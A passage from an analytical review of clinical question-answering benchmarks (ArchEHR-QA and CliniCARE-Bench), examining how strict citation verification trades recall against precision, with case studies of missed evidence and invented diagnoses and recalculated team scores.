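The team illustrates excessive strictness with the case of a patient who had "low-output, acute-on-chronic heart failure", meaning that long-standing heart failure had suddenly worsened and the heart was pumping too little blood. The system found the links to source sentences 5, 6, 13, 19 and 20, which cover procedures and outcomes. It missed sentences 10, 11 and 18, which give the circumstances of the admission and the evidence for the diagnosis.

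Part of that evidence was an ejection fraction of 25%, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumped out a quarter of its blood with each beat. A healthy heart pumps out more than half. The system also missed the patient's congestive hepatopathy, which is liver damage from blood backing up behind a failing heart.

A ban on inference affects sentences about procedures and diagnoses differently. Notes record procedures as events, so when an answer mentions a procedure, a source sentence usually does too. A diagnosis rests on measurements, and a sentence that reports a measurement may not name the diagnosis. A reader has to know the normal value to connect "25%" with heart failure. A cardiologist asked to justify the diagnosis might well cite that number first, but a strict verifier could justifiably reject it as support.

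If the answer key contained only these eight sentences, with one link each, and there were no wrong links, precision would be 1.0 and recall 0.63. The missing ejection fraction would have the same effect on the score as any other missing link.

A claim filter doesn't always drop a claim when a link to its source is missing. If another sentence in the note mentions heart failure, the filter would keep the diagnosis, and the reader would lose only the three missed sentences as evidence. If those three sentences were the only support, the filter would delete the diagnosis. The team prints neither the note nor the answer, so readers can't tell which would have happened.

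### Support spread over several sentences

Case 4 is an example of background that justifies a diagnosis. Support can also be implicit because it is spread over several sentences, because the note uses different words for the fact, or because the claim is a conclusion that no sentence states.

Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, describe an error by their system, which came first in evidence alignment. In Case 3, two source sentences jointly supported one claim, but the model linked the claim to only one of them and missed the other, which described warning symptoms. They attribute this largely to the missed sentence's different terminology. Their instructions may have contributed, because they allowed only explicit support and asked for a minimal set of sentences. This could lead a model to leave out a second sentence once it has found one that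 seems to cover the claim.

Some versions of their system made the model recheck every answer sentence that had no link. This couldn't have helped in Case 3, because the answer sentence already had one. The fallback in the HealthNLP_Retrievers system has the same limitation, as does Neural's rule that every answer sentence needs at least one link, because both act only when a result is empty, not when it is incomplete.

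In one answer from Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset, a clinician cited four source sentences for a single claim. The claim was that a woman recovering from abdominal surgery and a blood infection would continue antibiotics through a long-term catheter after discharge, because of bacteria in her blood cultures. It combines a treatment, a route, a time and a reason, which a note may well record in different places. A verifier that requires one sentence to state all of this could reject the claim. A verifier that accepts partial support from just one of the four cited sentences would keep it, although link recall for that answer sentence would be only 0.25. Link recall can therefore overstate how many true claims a filter drops.

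A more generous instruction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The prompt in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* asks for sentences that state the same specific fact, number or event, but adds "When in doubt, prefer inclusion". The team still found missing links where the model failed to connect a statement with all of its evidence. Some of the loss seems to come from models not noticing a connection, regardless of how strict the rule for accepting it is.

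### Different words for the same fact

The clinician wrote that the 88-year-old woman who had hit her head got antibiotics for "a lung infection", while the source sentence mentions pneumonia. Neural's rules allow paraphrases, so a strict verifier should accept this one. "LFTs and bilirubin continued an upward trend" is a looser match for "no improvement in liver function". The prompts ban inference but don't define where paraphrase ends and inference begins, so the result depends on the model.

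Wording can also cause a model to miss treatments. In Case 20, on the evidence identification subtask, Jonker and colleagues found that their model focused on explicit diagnostic terms and overlooked relevant sentences about treatments. This is the reverse of Case 4, where the filter kept the procedures and dropped the evidence for the diagnosis. Case 4 therefore doesn't show that filters generally lose diagnoses. A strict instruction probably didn't cause the omissions in Case 20 either, because the prompt the team used for its submissions on this subtask favoured recall.

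### Background, and when to cite it

*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes an alignment prompt that warns the model about four common errors:

1. Over-citing: linking a claim to sentences that give context instead of the sentence that states it.
2. Under-citing: leaving out links when several claims share a source sentence.
3. Synthesised conclusions: citing a sentence for an inference that no single sentence states.
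4. Structural text: citing section headers or symptom checklists.

Three of these errors are forms of linking too much. Under the first warning, a model should leave out a sentence about an ejection fraction if another sentence names the heart failure, but under the clinicians' key in Case 4, that omission is a mistake. Both positions are defensible, because a sentence that names the diagnosis is enough to check the claim, while the measurement explains it. The annotation guidelines favor including both in the key, since the clinician must cite every essential sentence somewhere in the answer.

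Following the fourth warning carries a similar risk. Section headers don't support any claim, but a list of symptoms in discharge instructions may be the only place in a note where the patient can find out when to come back. A model that avoids such lists could miss a sentence like the one in Case 3.

The clinician's answer about the antibiotics shows how under-citing lowers recall. Three of its sentences cite source sentence 5 and two cite source sentence 6, five links in all. A model that cited each source sentence only once would find two of the five, a recall of 0.4, even though it had identified all the evidence. The missed links require no inference, so not every missed link is a case of implicit support.

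### Conclusions that no sentence states

The same answer ends with "Therefore, the antibiotics were necessary during her hospital stay." The clinician cited nothing for this sentence. It answers the child's question directly, but the reader has to infer it from the pneumonia, the treatment and the recovery.

A system that leaves this sentence unlinked matches the key, so its alignment score doesn't drop. A claim filter with the same rule would delete the sentence. The child would still learn about the pneumonia and the recovery, so the loss is smaller than in the ERCP case, but the filter would have removed the only sentence that directly answers the question.

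Clinicians do not treat such conclusions consistently. The answer about the ruptured aortic aneurysm ends by saying that the surgery was "absolutely necessary because the patient arrested twice during the operation". This time the clinician cited a source sentence, which mentions the two cardiac arrests but not whether the surgery was necessary. The reasoning is also weak, because the rupture was enough to justify surgery and arrests during the operation can't have been the reason to start it. A strict verifier would reject this link and lose recall, but a careful reader might well reject it too.

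Some of the links that systems "miss" may therefore be ones that another clinician would not have made. Soni and Demner-Fushman report that a reviewer kept 81.3% of the words in the clinicians' answers, excluding common function words. They give no such figure for the links, so there is no human benchmark to compare with a recall of 71.1%.

### Plausible inventions

There is good reason to distrust inference. In Case 21, one of Jonker and colleagues' models correctly wrote that the patient had cirrhosis, but added two conditions the note did not support, portal gastropathy and Budd-Chiari syndrome. Portal gastropathy, a change in the stomach lining caused by high pressure in the vein that leads to the liver, is common in cirrhosis, so a verifier that accepts whatever fits the diagnosis could let it through. Budd-Chiari syndrome, a blockage of the veins that drain the liver, is rarer, and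 is more a possible cause of cirrhosis than a complication of it.

Inferring heart failure from an ejection fraction of 25% also takes medical knowledge, but the low value and liver congestion together leave little doubt about the diagnosis. Cirrhosis, by contrast, only makes portal gastropathy possible. The table compares a ban on inference with a rule that accepts a claim if the record leaves no reasonable doubt about it. The last column is a manual judgement.

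| Content of the record | Claim | Ban on inference | No reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tests and bilirubin keep rising | Liver function did not improve | Reject | Accept |
| Ejection fraction of 25%, congestive hepatopathy | The patient has heart failure | Reject | Accept |
| Pneumonia, antibiotics, improvement | The antibiotics were necessary | Reject | Accept |
| Two cardiac arrests during the operation | The arrests show that the operation was necessary | Reject | Reject |
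| Cirrhosis | The patient has portal gastropathy | Reject | Reject |
| Cirrhosis | The patient has Budd-Chiari syndrome | Reject | Reject |

The ban on inference rejects every row, so it removes the three sound inferences along with the inventions. The other rule would separate them, but only if the verifier has good medical judgement. The model that wrote about portal gastropathy presumably had a fair amount of medical knowledge too, and that knowledge made its invention plausible. The ban is cruder, but a person without medical training can check most of its decisions.

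Neither rule would have helped much in Case 29. The note was about treatment for a deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The model's answer left this out and instead discussed alcohol and Coumadin, a blood thinner. If the note supported those statements, a filter would keep an irrelevant answer. If it didn't, the filter would delete them but still not supply the missing information about the treatment.

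### The case for strictness as a safeguard

The HealthNLP_Retrievers team knew that its strict prompt missed sentences that support an answer only implicitly, but defended it as "a necessary safeguard for a rigorous verification layer". The team saw the linking stage as a final check that stops the model from making up connections the record doesn't state. It concluded that the strategy "successfully mitigated hallucinations" but lowered recall.

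The alignment score can't support that conclusion, because the subtask uses clinicians' answers, which contain no claims invented by a model to remove. The team acknowledges that in real use the system would have to link its own answers to the source sentences.

The team treats the system's MEDCON score of 38.7 as proof that its answers added no unsupported medical concepts. But MEDCON measures how closely the medical concepts in an answer match those in the clinician's reference answer, not whether the record supports them. A true fact from the note that the clinician left out lowers the score just as an invented one does, and answers scoring 38.7 could contain many of both.

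The strict prompt may not have caused the misses. The team varied its prompts for question interpretation and evidence identification but reports no looser version of the alignment prompt, so Gemini might have missed the ejection fraction in Case 4 even with one. The strict prompt is a plausible cause, because it told the model to leave out background and the model missed background. But the Yale team's experience shows that a model can also miss such links under a more generous instruction.

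The defence is stronger as a design argument. No sentence in the note for Case 21 supports portal gastropathy, so a verifier that properly applied the ban would reject it. Testing whether the filter rejects unsupported claims often enough to justify the lost recall would require running it on model-written answers and counting those claims before and after.

### From single cases to frequencies

These examples show how a strict filter can lose true facts, but not how often, because the researchers chose which cases to describe. The HealthNLP_Retrievers team writes that its model "occasionally" skipped implicit support, but doesn't say how many of the roughly 29 missed links per 100 were of this type. The UIC team lists errors without counts.

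Cases 3 and 4 are also not part of the test results. According to Majeedi and colleagues, cases 1 to 20 are for development, and the alignment test starts with case 21. The organisers withheld the test labels, according to Yurt and colleagues, so during the competition the teams could study missed links only on the development cases. Several teams also took the worked examples in their prompts from these 20 cases, which makes the cases an even less typical sample.

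By a rough estimate, only a small fraction of missed links has been examined. The recall values that the Yale-DM-Lab team reports for the development set fit a key of 138 links, or about seven per case. If the 147 test cases average the same number, the test key has about 1,000 links, and a system with 71.1% recall misses about 290 of them. Cases 3 and 4 together describe four missed source sentences.

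None of these teams reports how common each kind of implicit support is among the missed links. To measure this, researchers could draw 200 missed links at random and have two clinicians sort them independently. The clinicians would need extra categories for links that involve no inference and links they would not have made themselves. If a quarter of the sample were background for a diagnosis, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

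## Comparisons between systems on shared benchmarks

On a shared benchmark, many systems answer the same cases, which gives a rough test of how much strictness lowers recall. If strictness were the main reason systems miss evidence, the most precise systems should also have the lowest recall. Many do, but some of the best systems are precise without having low recall.

### Citations in 2025

Soni and colleagues published scores for 24 teams and their own baseline in the 2025 competition. The table shows the baseline and four of the teams under the reconciled answer key, which has 6.6 essential sentences per test case. The last column is an estimate, calculated as 6.6 × recall ÷ precision.

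| System | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Sentences cited per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 65.3% | 32.8% | 43.7% | 3.3 |
| heiDS | 63.0% | 24.6% | 35.4% | 2.6 |
| FK | 59.1% | 55.6% | 57.3% | 6.2 |
| LAMAR | 49.6% | 72.0% | 58.8% | 9.6 |
| Neural | 42.8% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 12.5 |

FK and Neural have nearly the same F1, but FK missed 44% of the essential sentences and Neural missed 19%. Neural missed fewer because it cited almost half of the average excerpt to support an answer of at most 75 words. BioNLP set no limit on the number of citations. A system that cited every sentence of every excerpt would have had a precision of 25.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40.4%, which is higher than the F1 of five of the teams.

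The baseline had the highest precision, although it did not check whether its citations supported the answer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answer and its citations together, and the organisers sent an answer back only if it broke the formatting or citation rules. By contrast, 20 of the 24 teams selected the evidence before writing. An answer of about five sentences that cites only what it uses will have few citations, so the baseline's low recall probably comes more from how it chose its citations than from a strict standard of support.

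Down the table from the baseline, each system gains recall and loses precision, but the gain per point lost shrinks. Recall rises by 3.7 points for each point of precision lost from the baseline to FK, by 1.7 from FK to LAMAR, and by 1.3 from LAMAR to Neural. If a single system could make these same trade-offs, the last few points of precision would lose it the most recall. But these are different systems, and for 20 of the 25 systems, at least one other had both higher precision and higher recall. KR Labs, which used verbatim templates, trailed LAMAR on both.

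Across all 25 systems, the correlation between precision and recall is only −0.26, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relationship. Without the team that came last on both measures, it is −0.50. More precise systems tend to find less, but precision is a poor predictor of how much a system will miss.

### The revised answer key

The baseline's F1 rose when the organisers replaced the preliminary key, and the same change reshuffled the teams, although their answers stayed the same.

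| Team | Sentences cited per case | Precision / recall / F1, preliminary key | Precision / recall / F1, reconciled key | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyola | 15.8 | 48.3 / 70.5 / 57.3 | 32.8 / 78.4 / 46.2 | 5th → 15th |
| ArgHiTZ | 12.8 | 55.8 / 65.9 / 60.5 | 38.0 / 73.6 / 50.1 | 1st → 12th |
| Neural | 12.5 | 55.4 / 63.8 / 59.3 | 42.8 / 81.0 / 56.0 | 3rd → 4th |
| LAMAR | 9.6 | 60.6 / 53.6 / 56.9 | 49.6 / 72.0 / 58.8 | 6th → 1st |
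| FK | 6.2 | 66.7 / 38.2 / 48.6 | 59.1 / 55.6 / 57.3 | 12th → 3rd |
| heiDS | 2.6 | 67.7 / 16.1 / 26.0 | 63.0 / 24.6 / 35.4 | 23rd → 22nd |

Every team's precision fell and every team's recall rose, as happens when a key gets shorter. The number of sentences FK cited can't have changed, so the size of the key must have changed in inverse proportion to recall divided by precision. For FK, that ratio rose from 0.573 to 0.941, a factor of 1.64, and the other teams' scores give nearly the same factor. The preliminary key must therefore have had about 10.8 essential sentences per case, compared with 6.6 in the final key.

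Clinicians marked far fewer sentences as essential after the revision, but most of the demoted sentences became supplementary. By the same kind of calculation, essential and supplementary sentences together averaged about 11.4 per case before the revision and 12.1 after it.

The shorter key helped teams that cited sparingly. Micro F1 equals 2 × correct citations ÷ (citations + key length), so a long list of citations lowers the score more when the key is short. BioNLP had told teams that the provisional scores should be "fairly close" to the final ones, but F1 rose by almost nine points for FK, whose list happened to be about as long as the new key, and fell by eleven for Loyola.

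The overall ranking, which also counts the wording of the answers, changed even more. DMIS Lab dropped from 1st to 19th overall, but only from 4th to 8th on citations. Most of its overall drop came from a second change, in which the organisers compared the systems' answers with the clinicians' answers instead of with the text of the notes and questions.

Neural's recall rose 17 points, from 64% to 81%, when the same answers were scored against a different list of required sentences. About two in five of the sentences on the first list had turned out to be optional. The rise is larger than the gap between any two of the leading alignment teams in 2026, so a recall figure is only meaningful relative to the list used to calculate it.

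### Evidence identification in 2026

Majeedi and colleagues, whose team Neural came first in evidence identification, give the scores of the top six on the 47 new test cases.

| Team | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Lenient precision | Lenient recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 77.8% | 67.6% |
| OptiMed | 56.7% | 71.3% | 63.2% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
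| Yale-DM-Lab | 52.3% | 75.7% | 61.9% | 68.0% | 75.7% |
| TJU222 | 54.6% | 70.0% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| TAMU-NLP-Lab | 56.7% | 65.9% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 65.9% |

Neural had eight points more precision than Yale but eight points less recall, which is the usual trade-off. OptiMed and TAMU-NLP-Lab had identical precision, but OptiMed's recall of essential sentences was 5.4 points higher, which a difference in strictness can't easily explain. None of the six systems selected especially few sentences. For every 100 essential sentences in the key, Neural selected about 112 sentences and Yale about 145.

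Lenient recall equals strict recall in every row. This would be nearly impossible under the 2025 rule, which lowers lenient recall when a system omits supplementary sentences, as Soni and Demner-Fushman confirm in the dataset's documentation. That is why LAMAR's 2025 recall was 72.0% under the strict score but only 57.4% under the lenient one. The 2026 figures fit a different rule, in which a supplementary sentence counts as correct if chosen but omitting it carries no penalty. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* still describes the lenient score as a comparison with both essential and supplementary sentences, although strict and lenient recall are also identical in its own results.

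The new rule is arguably better, because the old one marked down even the clinician's answer to the ERCP case. But the change means that lenient scores from 2025 and 2026 can't be compared. The winning lenient F1 rose from 64.2% (LAMAR) in 2025 to 72.4% (Neural) in 2026, but LAMAR's 2025 answers would also have scored 72.4% under the 2026 rule.

The winning strict F1 rose from 58.8% to 63.7% between the two years, calculated with the same formula. The increase doesn't measure progress, because the cases were different and the systems no longer had to produce an answer along with the evidence.

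### Evidence alignment in 2026

Majeedi and colleagues list the top eight of 15 teams on alignment, the subtask most like a claim filter. The last two columns, calculated from precision and recall, show how many links each team proposed per 100 links in the clinicians' key and how many of those proposed links were wrong.

| Team | Precision | Recall | F1 | Links proposed | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
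| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 88.0% | 75.9% | 81.5% | 86 | 10 |
| WisPerMed | 86.9% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 88 | 12 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 83.3% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 93 | 16 |
| OptiMed | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.3% | 99 | 19 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 83.6% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 91 | 15 |
| tt501 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 79.1% | 102 | 22 |
| Neural | 84.3% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 87 | 14 |
| KPSCMI | 86.2% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 83 | 11 |

The two teams with the highest recall, tt501 and OptiMed, had the lowest precision. tt501 proposed 16 more links per 100 than BIT.UA-AAUBS, and about four of the extra links were right and twelve wrong. In a claim filter, each wrong link could let an unsupported claim through, so recovering missed evidence this way has a large downside.

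BIT.UA-AAUBS, the team of Jonker and colleagues, had the highest precision in the table, and its recall was 4.4 points higher than KPSCMI's and 2.2 points higher than Neural's. Neural is the most useful comparison because it proposed almost the same number of links as BIT.UA-AAUBS. Its recall was lower because more of its links were wrong, not because it proposed fewer.

Yale, UIC, Neural and the ninth-placed system, described in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, all had a precision between 83.3% and 84.3%, but their recall ranged from 71.1% to 77.7%. Systems with nearly equal precision therefore differed by up to 6.6 points of recall, a substantial part of the roughly 29 points that the HealthNLP_Retrievers system lost. The rest may come partly from strictness and partly from debatable links in the answer key.

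The winner, BIT.UA-AAUBS, had strict instructions that allowed only explicit support. It also had worked examples in its prompt and took a majority vote among three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. A vote among different models can remove an error that only one of them makes, whereas repeated runs of a single model, as in Neural's pipeline, tend to repeat the same errors. This may be why BIT.UA-AAUBS did better, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

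Jonker and colleagues also submitted a much simpler system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with no examples and an explicit ban on inference. Its F1 was 81.2%, only 0.3 points below the winning entry and 2.6 above Neural's, although Neural applied a similar ban in three successive stages. They report only the F1 for this system, so its recall may have been lower, but a system that bans inference can clearly score near the top of the table.

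*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* concludes that recall was the main difference between teams, based on five teams with precision between 82% and 88% and recall between 71% and 78%. Among the eight teams in the table, however, precision varies slightly more than recall, by 9.8 points compared with 8.6.

The trade-off between precision and recall also looks steeper when only the top teams are compared. When systems have similar F1 scores, one with higher precision must have lower recall as a matter of arithmetic. In 2025, the correlation between precision and recall was −0.26 across the whole field but −0.88 among the top eight teams. The correlation of −0.72 across the eight teams here may therefore reflect their selection by F1 rather than a stronger trade-off than in 2025.

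### CliniCARE-Bench: precision and completeness in agents' reports

The alignment scores come from answers written by clinicians. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, scores text written by models, measuring how well its claims are supported and how much it leaves out.

The benchmark has 750 cases, made up of 25 audit questions each asked about 30 patients in MIMIC-IV. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system is an agent, a model that can select which parts of the record to look up. It searches laboratory values, medications, notes and other data, then writes a report with citations and one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

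Two of the scores correspond roughly to precision and recall:

- Claim-level citation precision is the share of the report's atomic claims that the cited evidence supports, with the right patient, hospital stay and time. A claim without a usable citation counts as unsupported, even if it is true.
- Finding coverage is the share of required findings that the report addresses. Clinicians specified four to eleven of these for each question.

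OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged both. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts. The "harness" is the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools.

| Model | Harness | Claim precision | Finding coverage | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 97.1% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 96.5% | 73.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 96.4% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
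| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 96.4% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 96.1% | 73.8% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | opencode | 94.0% | 76.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | opencode | 93.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | opencode | 92.5% | 78.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | opencode | 91.7% | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | opencode | 91.2% | 77.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | opencode | 90.8% | 76.4% | 68.7% |
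| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.3% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini CLI | 89.9% | 78.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 89.3% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 88.4% | 84.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% |

For most systems, omissions were a larger problem than unsupported claims. About 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims were unsupported, but its reports missed 23% of required findings. Opus 5 missed only 16%, but about 12% of its claims were unsupported. Unsupported claims went beyond the cited evidence three to five times as often as they contradicted it.

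Chatrath and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between claim precision and finding coverage, and describe it as a weak trade-off. Even that description may claim too much, because removing a single system changes the correlation substantially, to −0.08 without Opus 5 or −0.54 without Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low coverage is more simply explained by findings it never looked up than by caution about claims, since it consulted only 69% of the required parts of the record, while every other system consulted at least 81%.

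Claim precision varies more between harnesses than within them. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that it depends largely on the harness and not on the model's ability. This is plausible, but each company's models ran only in that company's own harness, so the effects of harness and model are hard to separate. They also ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three harnesses, but they report only verdicts, process and cost for that test, not claim precision. Another possible cause is the judge, GPT-5.5, which graded reports by OpenAI's models, including its own. Those models take the top five places. GPT-5.5 ranks fourth by unrounded scores, which is evidence against simple favouritism towards its own reports but not against favouritism towards OpenAI's other models. Chatrath and colleagues leave a test with an independent judge for later work.

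Sentence-by-sentence verification handles claims that something was not done badly. In one CliniCARE-Bench case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver disease. An infection of the fluid could have set off the confusion, but the record contains no sign that anyone took a sample, so infection can't be confirmed or ruled out from it. Seven of the 16 systems stated that infection had been excluded. A strict filter would rightly delete this claim, but it would also delete the correct statement that nobody had tested the fluid, because no sentence in the record supports it. CliniCARE-Bench gives credit for such statements and counts a properly targeted search that finds nothing as a valid use of the record.

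The benchmark shows that agents can write reports with 97% of claims supported and above-average coverage. It can't measure how much a filter would reduce recall, because no two of the 16 systems are strict and lenient versions of the same system.

### Models, budgets and test sets

The ArchEHR-QA teams differed in strictness and in almost everything else. For alignment, Neural used GPT-4.1 with an estimated 15 to 25 model calls per case, and UIC used five calls to GPT-5.2. Jonker and colleagues spent $109.45 on model access during the whole competition. For some teams, the CL4Health (2026) programme lists little more than the paper's title. WisPerMed and tt501 both mention prompts with retrieved material, but WisPerMed had the second-highest precision in alignment and tt501 the lowest of the top eight.

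The test sets are small. If the 47 cases for evidence identification average 6.6 essential sentences each, like the earlier ones, there are about 310 such sentences. A recall of 68% then has a margin of error of at least five points either way, so Neural's lead of 0.5 points in F1 over OptiMed could easily be chance. Alignment has roughly 1,000 links, which reduces the margin to about three points. Differences between teams are somewhat more reliable than these margins imply because the teams were tested on the same cases, but less reliable because systems tend to get links from the same case right or wrong together. The recall gap between BIT.UA-AAUBS and KPSCMI is probably real, but the smaller gap between BIT.UA-AAUBS and Neural may be chance.

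Teams also tuned their systems on only 20 development cases. The precision of UIC's alignment system fell from 85.1% on those cases to 83.6% on the test cases, but its recall fell from 87.0% to 76.3%. The instructions and voting rule were the same, so a system can lose more than ten points of recall on new cases without becoming stricter.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the ArchEHR-QA tables, and several in CliniCARE-Bench also have successors. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to what a system built today would miss.

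## Experiments that change strictness within one system

To measure how much strictness lowers recall, researchers can keep the model, prompt and cases the same and change only the cut-off. Competing teams differ in all of these, so a team with high precision and high recall may have a better model. Within one system, a looser cut-off applied to the same votes keeps everything the stricter one kept and adds more. Recall can therefore only rise or stay the same, and researchers can measure how much it rises and how many of the additions are wrong.

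Few teams have published such experiments. Majeedi and colleagues, whose alignment pipeline discards links with an average confidence below 0.9, report no score for any other cut-off. The published experiments change how many votes a sentence or link needs, or the point at which the model chooses its evidence, but none compares a prompt that bans inference with one that allows it. A higher vote threshold removes links that the model proposes inconsistently. Many of these links may rest on implicit support, but nobody has counted them.

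### Yale's votes on evidence

For evidence identification, *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes a vote among three OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Each model received ten worked examples and picked the source sentences it labeled necessary. The team compared a majority rule with a rule that accepted any sentence picked by at least one model, and also tested the second rule with a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1. The recall values on the 20 development cases fit a key of 121 essential sentences, so the counts in the last two columns can be worked out from them.

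| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sentences selected | Essential ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three models | 72.86% | 42.15% | 53.40% | 70 | 51 |
| Any of three models | 64.71% | 63.64% | 64.17% | 119 | 77 |
| Any of four models | 54.66% | 72.73% | 62.41% | 161 | 88 |
| Any of three models, plus "post-processing" | 54.75% | 80.99% | 65.33% | 179 | 98 |

Requiring only one vote instead of a majority added 49 sentences. Of these, 26 were essential sentences that at least one model had found but the majority rule had discarded, and the other 23 were not essential. The majority rule may have required all three votes, because the paper defines a majority as half the votes, rounded up, plus one. If the team applied that formula literally, it compared unanimity with any single vote and never tested two out of three.

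The voting rule affected recall more than the number of worked examples did. Under the "any vote" rule, recall was 56.2% with three examples, 63.6% with ten and 59.5% with nineteen, a spread of about 7 points. The difference between the two voting rules was 21 points.

The paper describes the extra step in the table's last row as "conservative post-processing", such as filtering out low-confidence candidates. A filter can only remove sentences, but this run selected 60 more than the run without the extra step. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the sampling. The paper doesn't explain what, so this row can't be used as evidence of what filtering does. The numbers are probably not a misprint, because the same configuration also had high recall and low precision on the test set.

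### UIC's threshold for links and Yale's rescue step

The alignment system in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* asks GPT-5.2 the same question five times and keeps a link if it appears in enough of the five runs. Lowering the threshold from four runs to three raised recall from 72.1% to 76.3% and lowered precision from 86.0% to 83.6%. The paper presents this comparison as a development result, but 83.6% precision and 76.3% recall are the system's test scores.

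If the test key has about 1,000 links, the lower threshold added about 42 correct links and about 32 wrong ones, so roughly 57% of the added links were correct. This agrees with the paper's breakdown by number of votes, in which links proposed by all five runs were correct 80% to 90% of the time, those with three votes 55% to 70%, and those with one vote 15% to 20%. Lowering the threshold further would therefore add mostly wrong links. Even with a three-vote threshold, the system missed almost a quarter of the clinicians' links. A lower threshold could recover only the missed links that got one or two votes, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

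The Yale team tried another way to recover missed links. After the vote, a "rescue" step compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. If an answer sentence and a source sentence have a similarity above 0.68, the system links them even if the models rejected or overlooked the link. The best development run with this step had an F1 of 88.81%.

*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* credits the step with a large gain by comparing this score with 83.39% for a different voting setup. The closest run without rescue, a pair of GPT-5 models with ten examples, already had 88.41%. That run found 122 of 138 links, and the run with rescue found 123. A difference of one link across 20 cases is too small to show that the step works. On the test set, the system with rescue had an F1 of 80.41%, and the team reports no test run without it. A version that used embedding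 similarity alone found only 42% of the links, and a third of those it proposed were wrong. Embeddings should help most when the note and the answer use different words for the same thing. They should help less with a link like the one from an ejection fraction of 25% to heart failure, where the two sentences may have little in common.

### UTSA-NLP: two votes out of twenty

A threshold can also be so low that it hardly filters anything. In *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, label each source sentence 20 times without seeing the rest of the note. Because the model tended to label everything not-relevant, the team counted a sentence as essential if it was labeled essential at least twice, and otherwise as supplementary if it was labeled supplementary at least once. An earlier threshold of about five in 20,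 based on the usual share of essential sentences in a note, had missed too many essential sentences.

In the team's best setup, the answer used both groups of sentences. Precision on the development cases was 41.6% and recall was 71.7%, compared with 49.3% and 26.1% without the thresholds. The looser rule nearly tripled recall, but it cited 238 of the 428 source sentences. Citing all 428 would have given an F1 of 48.8%, not far below the system's 52.7%.

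The team's error analysis suggests that the thresholds had to compensate for mistakes in both directions. For a question about a patient's oxygen flow, the model missed an essential sentence that mentioned "hypoxia" (low oxygen) and "respiratory failure", although any clinician would see the implicit support. It also labelled two sentences essential because they contained the acronym of the procedure in the question, although they didn't explain why doctors had chosen it.

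Shields-Menard and colleagues also replaced the model's selection with the clinicians' labels to find out how good the answers could get. The overall score was 74.58 with only the essential sentences and 61.90 with the supplementary ones added. The scoring explains much of this difference, so it is not strong evidence that supplementary sentences make an answer worse.

The supplementary citations alone lowered strict citation F1, one of the two scores averaged into the overall score, from 100 to 84.4, which accounts for 7.8 of the 12.7 points lost overall. The other score, similarity to a reference text, fell from 49.2 to 39.4. But *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025) reports that the reference text on the development set consisted of the essential sentences, which gives an advantage to an answer built from exactly those sentences. The UTSA system copied them word for word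 if they fit into 75 words. If the average used lenient citation F1 instead, the overall score would be higher with the supplementary sentences (69.7) than without them (66.8).

The runs better support the team's other conclusion, that choosing the right sentences matters a great deal. Similarity to the reference text was 32.1 when the model selected the sentences itself, compared with 49.2 for the clinicians' essential sentences.

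### Choosing evidence before or after answering

Strictness also depends on when a system narrows the evidence. Soni and Demner-Fushman gave three open-weight models the same 100 test cases under three prompting strategies. The models either wrote the answer and citations together, wrote the answer and then added citations, or worked only from sentences that a filter had selected by their similarity to the question. The table gives strict precision and recall.

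| Model | Answer and citations together | Answer first | Filtered evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3% / 32.8% | 59.5% / 39.8% | 67.3% / 29.0% |
| Llama 4 | 62.4% / 41.8% | 56.9% / 47.6% | 59.2% / 32.8% |
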